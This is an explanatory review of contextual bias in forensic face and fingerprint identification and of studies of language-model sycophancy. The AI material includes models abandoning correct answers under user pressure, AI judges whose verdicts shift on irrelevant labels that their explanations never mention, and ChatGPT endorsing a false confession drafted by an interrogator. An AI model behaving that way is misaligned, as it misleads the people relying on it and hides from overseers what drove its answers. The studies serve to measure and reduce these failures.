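Each ratio in the last column is 54.9% divided by the share for that lookalike. The ratios are approximate because the lineups with the man himself and those with lookalikes from the largest gallery involved different students and partly different faces. The study used only eight target faces, all of African-American men, and the number of wrong picks barely changed between the two smaller galleries. But police databases are far larger than the study's galleries. The search in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, covered about 49 million photographs.

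Argueta and colleagues have weaker evidence for their conclusion that larger galleries also make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Students who picked someone rated their confidence, on average, at 5.8 out of 10 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. The difference between the smallest and largest could easily be chance, and the averages include students who picked a filler.

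An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police from holding a lineup for a suspect identified through face recognition unless they have other evidence against him. This protects people implicated only by the algorithm, because other evidence raises the prior odds that the suspect is guilty. The requirement does not raise the likelihood ratio of the lineup itself, since an innocent lookalike still resembles the culprit as closely.

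### Does context make examiners more accurate?

Experiments give some support to the objection from Curley and colleagues that context sometimes makes examiners more accurate. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports a test in which 195 people watched short videos in the style of security footage and then judged whether a photograph showed the same person. When it did, being told that the faces matched made people more accurate, more confident and faster. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, cite another experiment suggesting that knowing DNA results can sometimes make fingerprint judgements more reliable.

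This is to be expected if the context usually points to the right answer. Most people treat a confession as strong evidence, so an examiner who follows it on a difficult print will probably be right more often. Thompson accepts this and describes a "criminalist's paradox", in which examiners who use the context improve their own chance of being right but make the court more likely to go wrong.

The paradox arises because the examiner and the court are answering different questions. The psychologist Jeff Kukucka, whom Sikorski and Gebharter quote, imagines an untrained person who always learns the DNA result before comparing two fingerprints and repeats it. This person would be right most of the time. But a court that already has the DNA result would learn nothing from the fingerprint report, whose likelihood ratio would be 1. When the DNA result was wrong, the fingerprint report would be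 wrong too, so the court would have no independent check on the error.

The critics have a point about the balance of errors. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* simulates a simple legal system with one eyewitness and one forensic examiner. When the examiner moved from a fairly strict threshold to a loose one, the share of guilty suspects convicted rose from 62% to 74%, and the share of innocent suspects convicted rose from 1.6% to 6.3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the suspects are guilty. Even with a false conviction counted as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the loosest threshold gave the best overall result when 90% of suspects were guilty, while the strictest was best when only 10% were.

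An examiner who could reliably tell strong cases from weak ones might therefore improve the overall result by adjusting the threshold. But examiners learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. The added risk also falls on innocent suspects against whom the other evidence happens to look strong.

The objection holds when one person makes the whole decision and counts each piece of evidence once. A physician making a diagnosis should consider symptoms, history and test results together, and a medical examiner ruling on a cause of death may properly read the dead person's letters. A specialist who interprets a single test for the physician is in a different position. Thompson describes a study of heart ultrasound scans in which experts who knew the patient's clinical history produced many more false positives. Likewise, an AI system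 needs the whole file if it must weigh the whole case, but not if it only compares two faces for someone else's decision.

Even when one person decides everything, evidence can be counted twice if their conclusion is later used as evidence. For example, a homicide ruling that relies partly on a neighbour's statement cannot corroborate that neighbour in court.

Nobody knows how much harm double counting does in real trials. Sikorski and Gebharter, who support keeping irrelevant facts from examiners, acknowledge that no one has tested how double counting affects verdicts. They doubt that anyone could, because researchers seldom know which verdicts are correct.

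### How bias passes from stage to stage

A criminal case has several stages where someone could catch a mistake. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror compares these stages to slices of Swiss cheese, a standard image in accident research. Every slice has holes, but a mistake gets through only if the holes line up. That is unlikely when the stages are independent, and much more likely when police, examiners and prosecutors share information.

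A bias cascade, one of two ways Dror says bias spreads, occurs when the same biasing information reaches several people. Police might tell a crime scene investigator that a death was a homicide, which affects what the investigator collects, and then tell the pathologist the same thing before the autopsy. Bias can also affect checks on earlier work. In April 2024, an Oregon court refused to let prosecutors present a second firearms examiner's verification because that examiner had known the first one's conclusion.

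In a bias snowball, each biased result influences the next person, who then adds another. For example, a DNA analyst hears that a witness identified the suspect, and a fingerprint examiner then hears about both the identification and the DNA result.

To see the difference, suppose a second examiner joins the case in the double-counting example and compares another print, one so poor that its true likelihood ratio is 1. The correct probability is therefore still 50%. The table, again with invented figures, shows what the decision-maker would conclude after multiplying everything together.

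| What the second examiner absorbs | Ratio reported | Final odds | Apparent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| The witness statement (cascade) | 10 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| The first examiner's report, which already includes the statement (snowball) | 1,000 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

Real examiners would rarely absorb other evidence so completely, but partial effects multiply in the same way. In *A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias*, Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2022) applied Bayes' rule to published experimental results and used simulations where no experiments existed. They found that even minor biases early in a forensic analysis could grow into large ones by the final judgement of guilt, though the simulations don't show how often this happens.

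The influence can also run both ways, as it apparently did in the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan who was convicted of rape and later cleared by further DNA testing. Thompson reports that the DNA analyst knew before running the test that the victim had identified Sutton, which may explain why she failed to notice that the results excluded him. The victim in turn knew about the DNA evidence when she testified, and this seems to have strengthened a shaky identification. The jury saw these as two separate pieces of evidence that agreed.

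## How questions, instructions and context change what a model claims

A detective's suspicion can influence a language model that reads the detective's message, much as the first examiner's report influenced the second examiner in the snowball example. An operator can pressure a model by stating a belief, disputing its answer, claiming authority, repeating a claim, demanding a decision or not allowing "inconclusive" as an answer.

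### How far a user's word should count

Users are sometimes right, so a model should ideally treat what they say as evidence and change its confidence only as much as that evidence justifies. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and the user says "I think it's B". If users say this three times as often when B is right as when A is right, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds on B rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so the model should still answer A but lower its confidence to 75%. If the user repeats the remark, the model's confidence should stay at 75%, because someone who has said it once will probably say it again whichever answer is right.

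The ideal is stricter when a model only compares two faces and someone else makes the decision. The model should ignore a detective's "we're fairly sure it's him" altogether, so that the detective's opinion isn't counted twice.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar ideal into two tests. A model should give the same answer with and without pressure, and different answers when the evidence points in opposite directions. The second test is needed because a model that never changed its answer would pass the first.

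Training on human approval may push models away from this ideal by rewarding agreement. Mohsin and colleagues add that the usual method gives each answer a single score, which does not distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring the evidence. Another possible cause is that a model that cannot work out the answer has little basis for disagreeing with a confident user.

### Claims that are hard to check

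In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's tendency to yield to a user depends on how hard the user's claim is to check. They put 200 questions to eight models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question. The user then pushed one answer in three further messages, whatever the model replied. If the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one. Two other AI models labelled the replies. Three human annotators checked 120 replies on which those two models agreed, and the annotators' majority label matched the models' label for 118 of them.

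| What the user pushed | Share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue disproves | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that only several clues together disprove | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for a quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
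| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The logic puzzles are the best evidence that models accept a user's false claim more often when it is harder to disprove. A puzzle might give clues about neighbours and their pets, and the user might wrongly insist that the Dane owns the dog. Software measured difficulty as the smallest number of clues needed to disprove the claim. The researchers compared easy and hard questions about the same puzzle with the same clues. All eight models accepted the false claim more often on the hard questions, by 7 to 43 percentage points. When disproving the claim took 12 or 16 clues, the models accepted it in 48% of conversations.

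Most of these concessions came from models that could not solve the puzzle. The researchers judged which puzzles a model could solve from its first answers in other conversations. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310) about hard puzzles they solved reliably, and in 35.5% (114 of 321) about hard puzzles they could not solve.

Yang and colleagues then reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning. Both models solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer, which they had previously done 19.2% and 12.5% of the time. The comparison covers only two models and leaves out some of the largest problems, on which Claude Sonnet 5 reached its text limit before answering.

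When a model gives in to a user's guess on an unsolvable puzzle, it loses little accuracy, since its own answer was probably wrong too. But the user may mistake the repeated guess for a second opinion.

The questions about unknowable quantities come closest to measuring false certainty, because a model that gives an exact figure is claiming more than anyone can know. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never adopted the user's figure, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. A model cannot find a figure that does not exist by reasoning more, so the result probably depends on how the developer trained the model.

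The user's tactics made little difference. In one version the user only repeated the claim. In 12 others the user added an opening, such as an appeal to authority, a false account of earlier events or a show of despair, before pushing the answer in the same words. Models gave in 15.0% of the time to plain repetition, 12.9% when the opening contained a logical fallacy and 13.2% when it was emotional. Pushing repeatedly also made little difference, since 84% of the final concessions had already appeared after the first push.

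A statistical analysis of the results gave the same ranking. Removing the kind of question from the analysis lowered its measure of fit by 0.485, from 0.523. Removing the choice of model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the tactic by 0.009. But these figures depend on the mix of questions, a problem the matched puzzles do not have. The range from 1% for facts to 77% for personal choices makes the kind of question look very important, and endorsing someone's personal choice is not an error in the way a wrong answer is.

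### Answers the model already doubts

A model may answer a question more or less consistently even when no answer is correct. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. Each model judged each story 21 times, which showed how consistent its verdict was. The researchers then replayed one of its answers, followed by a line from the user, and compared the outcome with a control replay without that line.

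Pushback from the user increased changed verdicts more on stories that had clearly divided the model's own verdicts than on stories where all 21 verdicts agreed. The difference was about 40 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and about 37 points when the user challenged the verdict mildly without naming an alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 26 points more often on average when the user stated the opposite opinion, but 92 points more often on the ten stories that had divided its verdicts. Human examiners are also most easily swayed on ambiguous items.

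Opinions could change even verdicts that a model gave consistently. Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it all 21 times, but one line of disagreement changed its verdict to "wrong". Stories with consistent verdicts contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions affected most, because there were so many of these stories.

Models differed in whether an opposing opinion or a mild challenge changed their verdicts more. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Insults had less effect than polite challenges. An operator therefore cannot work out which remarks to avoid from a single sycophancy score for each model.

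Pushback can also improve an answer. Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pressure and 70% to 91% under four of the six polite remarks. Of those replies, 85% to 94% ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any working, and under an opposing opinion it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. A count of changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's checking from Haiku's giving in.

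Showing the working can also make a model less likely to abandon an answer under pressure, whether the answer is right or wrong. When the researchers inserted a full, correct derivation into Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply, pressure made the model abandon the answer only 4 to 6 points more often, compared with 17 to 32 points when the reply gave only the result. Inserting a derivation with a deliberate mistake also made the model less likely to abandon the wrong answer when the user expressed doubt. This evidence is tentative because the benefit for correct answers was not clear on a fresh set of problems.

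### Whether the form of pressure matters

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found that the form of pressure mattered a lot. They tested five models that reason about images, using clock faces, pathology images, mathematical diagrams and photographs that invite racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it had first answered correctly. They then suggested a wrong answer in one of five ways, either with the question or after the model had replied. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged across the five models.

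| Form of pressure | Together with the question | After the model's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of the wrong answer | 58% | 52% |
| Claimed authority | 45% | 35% |
| Appeal to what other people think | 40% | 41% |
| The user's stated belief | 30% | 33% |
| Expressed conviction | 24% | 24% |

When the researchers reworded each form of pressure, the plain statement and the claim of authority remained the two strongest of those that came with the question. The order of the weaker forms was less certain.

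The two experiments varied different things, so this result may not contradict Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used the same assertion every time and added an appeal in front of it, so they measured the appeal's effect. Islam and colleagues changed the form of the assertion. In both experiments, a plain assertion worked at least as well as one backed by authority or emotion. One possible reason, which neither experiment tested, is that "the answer is X" reads like information, while "I believe the answer is X" marks the claim as one person's opinion.

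In both experiments, the task mattered. Islam and colleagues found signs of capitulation in the models' reasoning on 64% of pathology questions when the pressure came with the question, compared with 16% for the stereotype photographs. Some of that difference may reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy. The models answered between 79 and 99 of the 150 yes-or-no pathology questions correctly, and guessing would have produced about 75 correct answers, so some of the correct answers they later gave up were probably lucky guesses.

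A further test supports this reading. The researchers took questions on which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced before the pressure, leaving the user's wrong claim in place. After this change, 79% of the answers about the mathematical diagrams became correct again, but only 31% of those about the pathology images did.

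### Questions that demand a verdict

A yes-or-no question hides a model's doubt even when the person asking doesn't favour an answer. A model that puts the probability of a match at 55% and one that puts it at 99% may both reply "yes". Huang and Zhang used this kind of forced choice throughout. Even the models' free-form replies had to end in one of two verdicts, after a request that began "To settle it one way or the other". So some of the large effects on doubtful stories may come from cases where a model would otherwise have declined to choose.

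The format can also bias the answers. Huang and Zhang asked some questions both as "Was the action wrong?" and as "Was the action acceptable?" A consistent model should say yes to exactly one of them. Under pressure, the balance of answers moved clearly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user remark, and towards "yes" in nine. The largest shift was 26 percentage points. An operator who asks only "Is this the same man?" could not detect such a shift.

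None of these experiments compared the same items with and without an "inconclusive" option, so it is unknown how much such an option would reduce false certainty. Models might also use it to avoid difficult questions they could have answered.

### Changed answers and changed confidence

Almost all of these results are counts of changed answers, so they don't include cases where a model's confidence changes but its answer stays the same. If a model moves from 60% to 95% confidence in an answer after a remark that contains no evidence, for example, it has gained unjustified confidence that these counts would leave out.

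*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) measured whether a model's stated confidence drifts as it builds on its own earlier replies, an effect called self-anchoring. The study followed each question with four prompts that expressed neither agreement nor doubt, such as "Can you explain your reasoning step by step?"

Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the conversation. Most of the fall came from open-ended questions, where its confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, but both changes could easily be due to chance. On factual and technical questions, all three models stayed close to 100%.

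Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise in all three models, so the results count against a general rule that longer conversations make models more certain. However, each model answered only 15 questions in these conversations. The study also reports changes in calibration that are hard to accept. Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when it received the same questions a second time in fresh conversations. The measure was probably unstable, because Gemini had no memory of its first attempt that could explain the improvement.

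There is even less evidence about instructions to sound certain. Harshavardhan cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which models became worse at judging their own knowledge when prompted to be decisive. Neither Harshavardhan nor Yang and colleagues gave the models standing instructions like those a company might write for its assistant, so their results cannot show how much a demand for a confident tone raises stated confidence, or whether it also changes the answers.

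### False admissions

A model can also accept a false claim about itself. The Intercept describes an interrogation of ChatGPT by Paul Heaton, a criminology researcher and academic director of the Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. He spent a weekend trying to make it confess to hacking his email and texting his contacts, neither of which it could do.

Heaton used the Reid technique, a confrontational method from the 1950s that is still standard in most US police departments. It begins with an accusation and aims to produce a confession rather than gather information. ChatGPT denied the accusation, and continued to deny it after Heaton said that things would go better if it admitted what it had done.

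He then lied to ChatGPT, as US police may legally do to suspects. He named a real employee of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and claimed this person had told him that a design flaw had let ChatGPT into his email. According to Heaton, ChatGPT indicated that this was impossible but that it could not disprove his claim. Finally, he offered to draft a confession and worked on the wording until ChatGPT would endorse it.

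The final text includes Heaton's made-up finding that an OpenAI investigation had traced the messages to a system associated with the chat session. The next words are "I accept this conclusion", followed by an offer to help prevent a recurrence.

This is narrower than saying that ChatGPT had hacked the account. ChatGPT accepted a supposed finding by OpenAI, the organisation best placed to investigate. If OpenAI had really reached that conclusion, accepting it might have been reasonable. ChatGPT's mistake was to treat a user's unsupported report of a finding as the finding itself. As with the puzzles, threats failed but a claim that ChatGPT could not check succeeded.

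Kassin, who has long studied false confessions, told The Intercept that ChatGPT doesn't experience the stress, fatigue and sleep deprivation that make people vulnerable to confessing falsely. "If ChatGPT can be induced into a false confession, then who isn't vulnerable?" he asked. About 29% of people exonerated by DNA testing had falsely confessed. Darrel Parker, whose confession to the rape and murder of his wife made the Reid interrogation technique famous, also turned out to be innocent.

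But ChatGPT's confession is weak evidence about human suspects, because training can make a model agreeable for reasons unrelated to stress. The evidence is also one researcher's account, and the article doesn't include a full transcript or identify the version of ChatGPT. Heaton kept changing his tactics and wording until something worked, so the case shows that a false admission is possible but can't be used to estimate how often one would occur.

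Some models make false admissions without any interrogation. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked three ordinary models about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into them, such as making up academic citations. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to the behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, and two newer Qwen models in 0% to 2.5%. Each behaviour had 40 questions, so the highest rate represents eight false admissions.

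Small changes of wording also affected the answers. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that a model with no implanted goal often made one up when pressed to name one. An admission in reply to a leading question is therefore weak evidence about the model.

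### Labels that change a verdict silently

Irrelevant information can influence a model even when the operator asks a neutral question. Developers often use a language model to pick the better of two answers. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with an invented date or source, then swapped the labels.

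On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. Gemini's preference moved by 16 points. GPT-4o's choices also moved by 18 points when the labels "expert" and "unknown source" were swapped. The judges had to explain each choice briefly, and none of their explanations mentioned a label.

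*The Judge Who Never Admits* reports similar tests with six AI judges. Dates had the largest effect on Claude 3 Haiku, shifting its choices between stories by 71 points, although it never mentioned them. On factual questions, Gemma-3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates did not prevent the bias. On stories, Gemma-3 never mentioned the dates, and Qwen3 mentioned them in only 5% of its explanations.

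Some of these shifts may be defensible. A factual answer dated 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. It is harder to see why a date should affect the quality of a story. The judges were all older models, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

### Relevant context that judges ignore

Models can also respond too little to information that should change their verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether a request to a chatbot was unsafe (*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*). They gave the judges unfamiliar rules, for example that any mention of sexual content was unsafe but any mention of self-harm was safe. On a set of requests in four languages, the new rules should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

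When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges became more than twice as responsive to the same rules, so failure to understand the rules cannot be the whole explanation. The word "unsafe" apparently triggered standards from training that outweighed the written instructions. In casework, an operator who gives a model a laboratory's criteria for an inconclusive comparison cannot assume that the model will apply them.

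The judges benefited more from new facts when they knew little about the subject. Explanations of recent slang and events raised their average score on a combined measure of accuracy by about 10%. Explanations of regional terms, many of which the judges probably knew already, did not consistently help.

Alloula and colleagues also attached explanations that belonged to other requests, and performance did not drop notably. This finding qualifies the studies of date and source labels, because it shows that irrelevant text does not always distort a verdict. Irrelevant information may do most harm when it favours one answer, as the label "expert" does and a misplaced definition does not.

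### What training against sycophancy can cost

Training a model to keep its answer under pressure may also make it resist evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in four small open models. When a model had answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. Models that had answered wrongly received a note with evidence for the right answer.

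Before any special training, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, averaged over four sets of questions. They corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading the note, but only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

The researchers then trained the models on examples of keeping a correct answer under pressure. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers on a fact-checking test 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 54 points less often after reading the evidence. A model trained this way might resist a detective's hunch but also ignore a sharper photograph that should change its answer.

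On questions about little-known people and works, however, the same training improved both skills in Llama-3.1-8B, which yielded 42 points less often and corrected itself 10 points more often. In Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least to begin with, the training increased yielding on all four tests. Training on both skills together reduced the conflict between them, but still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and test. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components were involved in yielding to pressure and in responding to evidence, which may explain why it is hard to train a change in one without changing the other.

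Mohsin and colleagues got better results by rewarding the two skills separately. For each question, they prepared two sets of evidence that supported opposite answers, and recorded how the model responded to each without pressure. During training, a user who claimed authority pushed one of the answers, and the model earned a reward for staying close to its earlier response to the same evidence. Since that response depended on the evidence, the model could not earn the reward simply by giving the same answer every time.

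In all five models that Mohsin and colleagues trained, resistance to pressure and faithfulness to the evidence both improved. On an outside test with forms of pressure absent from the training, one type of sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points. However, they mainly measured how closely the meaning of a model's reply under pressure matched its reply without pressure, whereas Ma and colleagues counted how often a model corrected its own mistakes. The improvement therefore does not show that separate rewards would prevent the losses that Ma and colleagues found.

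## How scores, rankings and wording sway the human reader

Training a model to resist pressure protects only its output, and the way that output is presented can still change what a reader concludes. A ranked list puts someone first, a score makes one face seem a better match than another, and a one-word verdict hides how close the decision was. Researchers can isolate these effects by keeping the fingerprints or faces the same and changing only the ranking, score or verdict shown with them.

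### First place on a fingerprint list

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether the order of a candidate list affects fingerprint examiners. A journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), followed. In the main experiment, 23 qualified examiners compared 160 crime-scene prints with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, making 55,200 comparisons. They used their normal software and believed they were doing casework. About half of the lists contained the true match. The researchers placed it at or near the top or bottom of the list, and varied the position of the same match between examiners.

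Examiners spent longer on the true match when it came first, but they were not clearly better at recognising it. They missed it 26.2% of the time at the top of the list and 26.3% at the bottom, with slightly higher rates in between. Position affected the miss rate only in fast comparisons, where examiners missed more matches lower down the list. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* therefore overstates the result in reporting that examiners more often declared the top print a match whether or not it was one.

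The evidence is stronger for false matches, although there were few of them. Examiners matched a print to the wrong person 49 times, mostly choosing the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, which suggests a slip with the mouse. The other 12 errors also clustered near the top of the list.

Resemblance could explain this pattern, because the software puts the most similar prints first. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes chose a wrong print near the top when the true match was further down the same list. But a distorted print can look more like a stranger's finger than like its true source, so this does not rule out resemblance. A second experiment is more informative because it shuffled some of the lists. Its 31 false matches again clustered at the top. In lists of 10, false matches were more common when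 the order was shuffled, but in lists of 20 shuffling made no clear difference.

The similarity scores affected examiners less than the ranking did. Dror and Wertheim considered it too early to recommend hiding the ranking, because it is also useful. Most genuine hits come first, so it may be sensible to spend more time at the top of the list.

### Seeing someone else's verdict first

A ranking only suggests an answer, but many face recognition systems give one. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried the "same"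 label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the rest. The results exclude 33 people who misjudged simple pairs of celebrity faces.

| Label shown with the faces | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels shifted the volunteers' threshold for calling two faces the same, but hardly changed their overall accuracy or their ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones. News of a confession may shift a fingerprint examiner's threshold in the same way.

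The average rating differed by only 0.39 points between the two labels. But near the middle of the scale, a label could turn an unsure answer into a fairly certain match, although it contained no information about the faces. Computer and human labels had almost the same effect, even though 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said the same of computers. So at least part of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow an earlier answer.

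Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found a similar result with a different task. They asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that was wrong for half the faces. People followed the guidance for an average of 48.4 faces when they thought it came from AI and 46.9 when they thought it came from humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

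Participants followed the guidance on about 13 more faces when it was right than when it was wrong, with 40 faces in each group. In an earlier study, people classified these faces correctly about 72% of the time without guidance. Anyone who did equally well and ignored the guidance would have agreed with it on about 29 of the 40 faces where it was right and 11 of the 40 where it was wrong, a gap of 18. The smaller gap of 13 suggests that wrong guidance misled people more than they filtered it out, although Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically.

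### Random scores and random criminal records

A face search can show its user both a score and a biography. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, by Stewart and Kukucka, tested each in a separate task. The participants were 149 American adults recruited online, one of whom did not complete the biography task. In each task, they compared a robber's face from a surveillance camera with three candidates, all presumably innocent. They rated how similar each candidate looked, then chose one as the robber or answered "none of them".

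In the score task, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the biography task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the military. Each face received its score or biography at random.

| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
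| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores affected how similar the faces seemed but not whom people chose. The criminal record clearly affected choices, but its effect on the ratings was weaker. The overall test of whether biography changed the ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), although the direct comparison between the criminal record and military service met it.

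The last column leaves out everyone who answered "none of them". Counting all participants, about 29% chose the man with the supposed record, compared with 15% and 13% for the other two. The robber was never among the candidates, so every choice was a mistake. In the score task, 74% of participants chose someone, compared with 57% in the biography task. All three scores were high, so participants may have assumed that someone on the list must be the robber, but the two tasks also used different faces, which could explain the difference.

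Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge several weaknesses. None of the trials included the culprit, so they could not measure whether the extra information ever helped people find him. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the biography task were Black, while 69% of participants were white. People generally find faces of another race harder to tell apart, so the stronger effect of biography on choices might reflect a harder task. Participants also paid poor attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. Some may have noticed that a man had been in prison without realising that this gave him an alibi.

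Another problem with the score task is that the first candidate always had the highest score and the third the lowest, although the faces changed places. Being first might therefore partly explain the higher ratings, since the fingerprint experiments suggest that position alone can matter. The biographies were not tied to position, so the finding about criminal records is more secure.

### What happens when people oversee an accurate algorithm

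The labels or scores in these experiments were random, but real face recognition is often more accurate than its users, so following it should usually help. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) examined this in five experiments. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces unaided, then another 84 with or without a simulated system's verdict. The researchers chose in advance any pairs the system would get wrong.

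| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75% | 83% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76% | 87% |
| Accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 77% | 84% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74% | 81% |
| Wrong only on pairs easy for people | 90.5% | 75% | 83% |
| Wrong only on pairs hard for people | 90.5% | 77% | 83% |
| Poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 74% | 74% |
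| Poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76% | 75% |

Good systems made people more accurate, but people using one were always less accurate than the system alone. In the first experiment, the system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, and participants knew how accurate it was. Even if they repeated both of its mistakes, they must have overruled it when it was right on at least 14% of pairs.

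Participants were also poor at catching the system's errors, even when it was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Accuracy on those pairs fell when the wrong verdict appeared beside them, although these are the errors a human overseer should find easiest to correct.

The poor system did not make people noticeably worse, so they had not simply deferred to it. They had trouble knowing when to trust it. Humans and algorithms also tend to find some of the same pairs difficult, which limits how often one can correct the other. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which averaging independent judgements from a person and an algorithm was more accurate than either alone, but an overseer who sees the algorithm's verdict first does not judge independently.

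The participants were members of the public paid £2.50 each, and the algorithm the researchers based the system on had made no mistakes on these faces. Errors from a real system on blurred footage might be easier or harder to notice.

### Scores compared with yes-or-no verdicts

A face recognition system's "match" can hide uncertainty, just as a language model's "yes" can. If the threshold is 0.50, scores of 0.52 and 0.95 both produce a "match". Carragher and Hancock found no clear benefit from adding the score to the verdict, but their participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the study might have missed a change in their confidence.

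Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, let people state their confidence. Participants in London judged 160 pairs of faces, first without help and then with the output of a real face recognition system. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at a border or a bank. One group of 54 saw similarity scores, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

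People who saw the system's scores and people who saw only its verdicts improved by about the same amount at telling matches from mismatches. The scores had a clearer effect on confidence. People who saw them changed their confidence more the further the score was from the threshold. People who saw only verdicts changed their confidence by a similar amount for clear and borderline pairs, which Mueller and colleagues call overconfidence on the difficult pairs. The system happened to be right about all 160 pairs, so greater confidence did no harm in the test, but it would be dangerous with a system that makes mistakes near its threshold.

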